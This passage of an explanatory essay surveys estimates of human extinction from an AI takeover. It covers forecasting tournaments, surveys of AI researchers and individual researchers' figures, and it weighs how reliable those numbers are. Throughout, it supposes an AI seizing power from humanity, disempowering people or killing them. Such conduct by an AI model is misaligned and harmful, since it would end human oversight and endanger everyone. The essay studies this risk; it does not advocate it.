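Levin thinks outcomes between few deaths and extinction are rare. People who saw the oceans begin to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or wipe them out. Armies and hospitals keep deaths down until something overwhelms them, after which deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

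This is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would kill 35 or 50 per cent of people, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill the last 0.01 per cent. Everyone on an airliner hits the ground together, whereas the people of Tristan da Cunha are a long way from any fighting and could not put up much resistance. Levin's figure also covers both extinction and outcomes in which some people are kept alive in a zoo.

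The philosopher William MacAskill is much more hopeful. In a discussion under Hutchinson's (2026) *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he wrote that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that humans survive past 2100 is more than 50 per cent, and perhaps 80 per cent or more. His main reason, which Christiano and Greenblatt also give, is that sparing people would take very few resources.

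His condition is broader than Greenblatt's, because he thinks people would feel fairly content in most cases of disempowerment. His deadline is also much earlier, so he would count humanity as surviving even if the AIs' industry killed the last islanders in 2130.

Yudkowsky and Soares give no percentage in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare the title of their book to shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison, when nobody would mention that a miracle cure is possible. They assume that people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, and they predict a takeover rather than assume one. Soares confirmed in September 2026 that he means literally everyone, "like the last human drawing the last breath", according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

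Greenblatt's calculation could represent their view using the same steps. They would put a very low number in the first one, and the result would be above 90 per cent.

### Estimates that include the chance of avoiding a takeover

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. The organisers' announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6 per cent among specialists and 1 per cent among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, even after excluding answers of zero and the top and bottom 5 per cent of the rest.

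*The Extinction Tournament* reports that months of discussing their reasons changed hardly any forecasters' minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the tournament's organisers then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, the median probability given for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

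The groups' median forecasts were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent, when they considered the next 1,000 years and a broader range of bad outcomes, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. Many of the sceptics evidently expected bad outcomes after 2100, so forecasts for that year are a poor guide to what would *eventually* happen.

Newer surveys of AI researchers use a different outcome, which is AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers gave this a median chance of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the December 2024 survey from the same series, published in September 2026, the median had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek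 lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

These answers count human extinction and human disempowerment together, so we can't tell from them how many researchers expect extinction. Estimates for extinction alone could be much lower. At a February 2026 summit for people who work on such risks, the median answer to a similar question was 25 per cent, but one participant said they put extinction itself below 10 per cent.

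In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, again asked about deaths, this time whether AI would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. That threshold is far short of extinction, since a disaster of that size could leave more than seven billion survivors.

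In September 2026 several prominent researchers did give figures for extinction itself:

- Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on giving AI systems human values, put it above 10 per cent within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary says "this decade", which moves the deadline forward by about six years.
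- Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thought 10 per cent within a decade was not unreasonable, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets this beside an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

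Christiano also said that month that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His statement is about takeover, so it doesn't show whether he has changed his mind about how many people would die.

Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can also disagree sharply about how likely a takeover is and whether anyone would survive it. One might think a takeover 40 per cent likely, and extinction 25 per cent likely if it happens. The other might think a takeover only 11 per cent likely, but extinction about 90 per cent likely if it happens.

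### How much weight the numbers can bear

All of these figures are personal judgements. Forecasters can test their estimates of elections or rainfall against thousands of past cases, but there are no known cases of a superintelligence taking over. Even Freitas-Groff, who starts from the frequencies of past events, has to decide which events resemble an AI takeover. Christiano warned that his answer might be 33 per cent one day and 66 the next, and asked people to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and was sorry that the editors of an online forum featured them for lack of something better.

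Estimates depend heavily on who answers. About 10 per cent of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied. Its organisers think it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues used to find participants. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, who were presumably more worried than most people, gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the talks began.

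Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions presupposed that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, also warns about the effects of framing. In the 2024 survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave even odds that every *occupation* would be open to automation only by 2098. Wording that shifts a date by 56 years could easily shift a probability from 5 per cent to 10.

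Agreement between many estimates can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey question, and their answers came to about 10 per cent. But the models learned from text that people wrote, some of which probably discusses the same surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims need to be open to disproof and that warnings of extinction are not. A forecast that extinction will happen by a given date can turn out wrong, but if the forecast is only a 10 per cent chance, survival is little evidence of whether that estimate was sensible. If you start out thinking the risk over a decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and everyone survives the decade, the probability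 that it was 10 per cent falls only from 50 per cent to 47 per cent.

Greenblatt doubts that the exact probability of extinction should change what people do, because a takeover would be a disaster even if most of humanity survived it. Christiano says much the same, and gives it as a reason he hasn't thought harder about the question. This may explain why careful estimates of who would survive are so much rarer than warnings about extinction.
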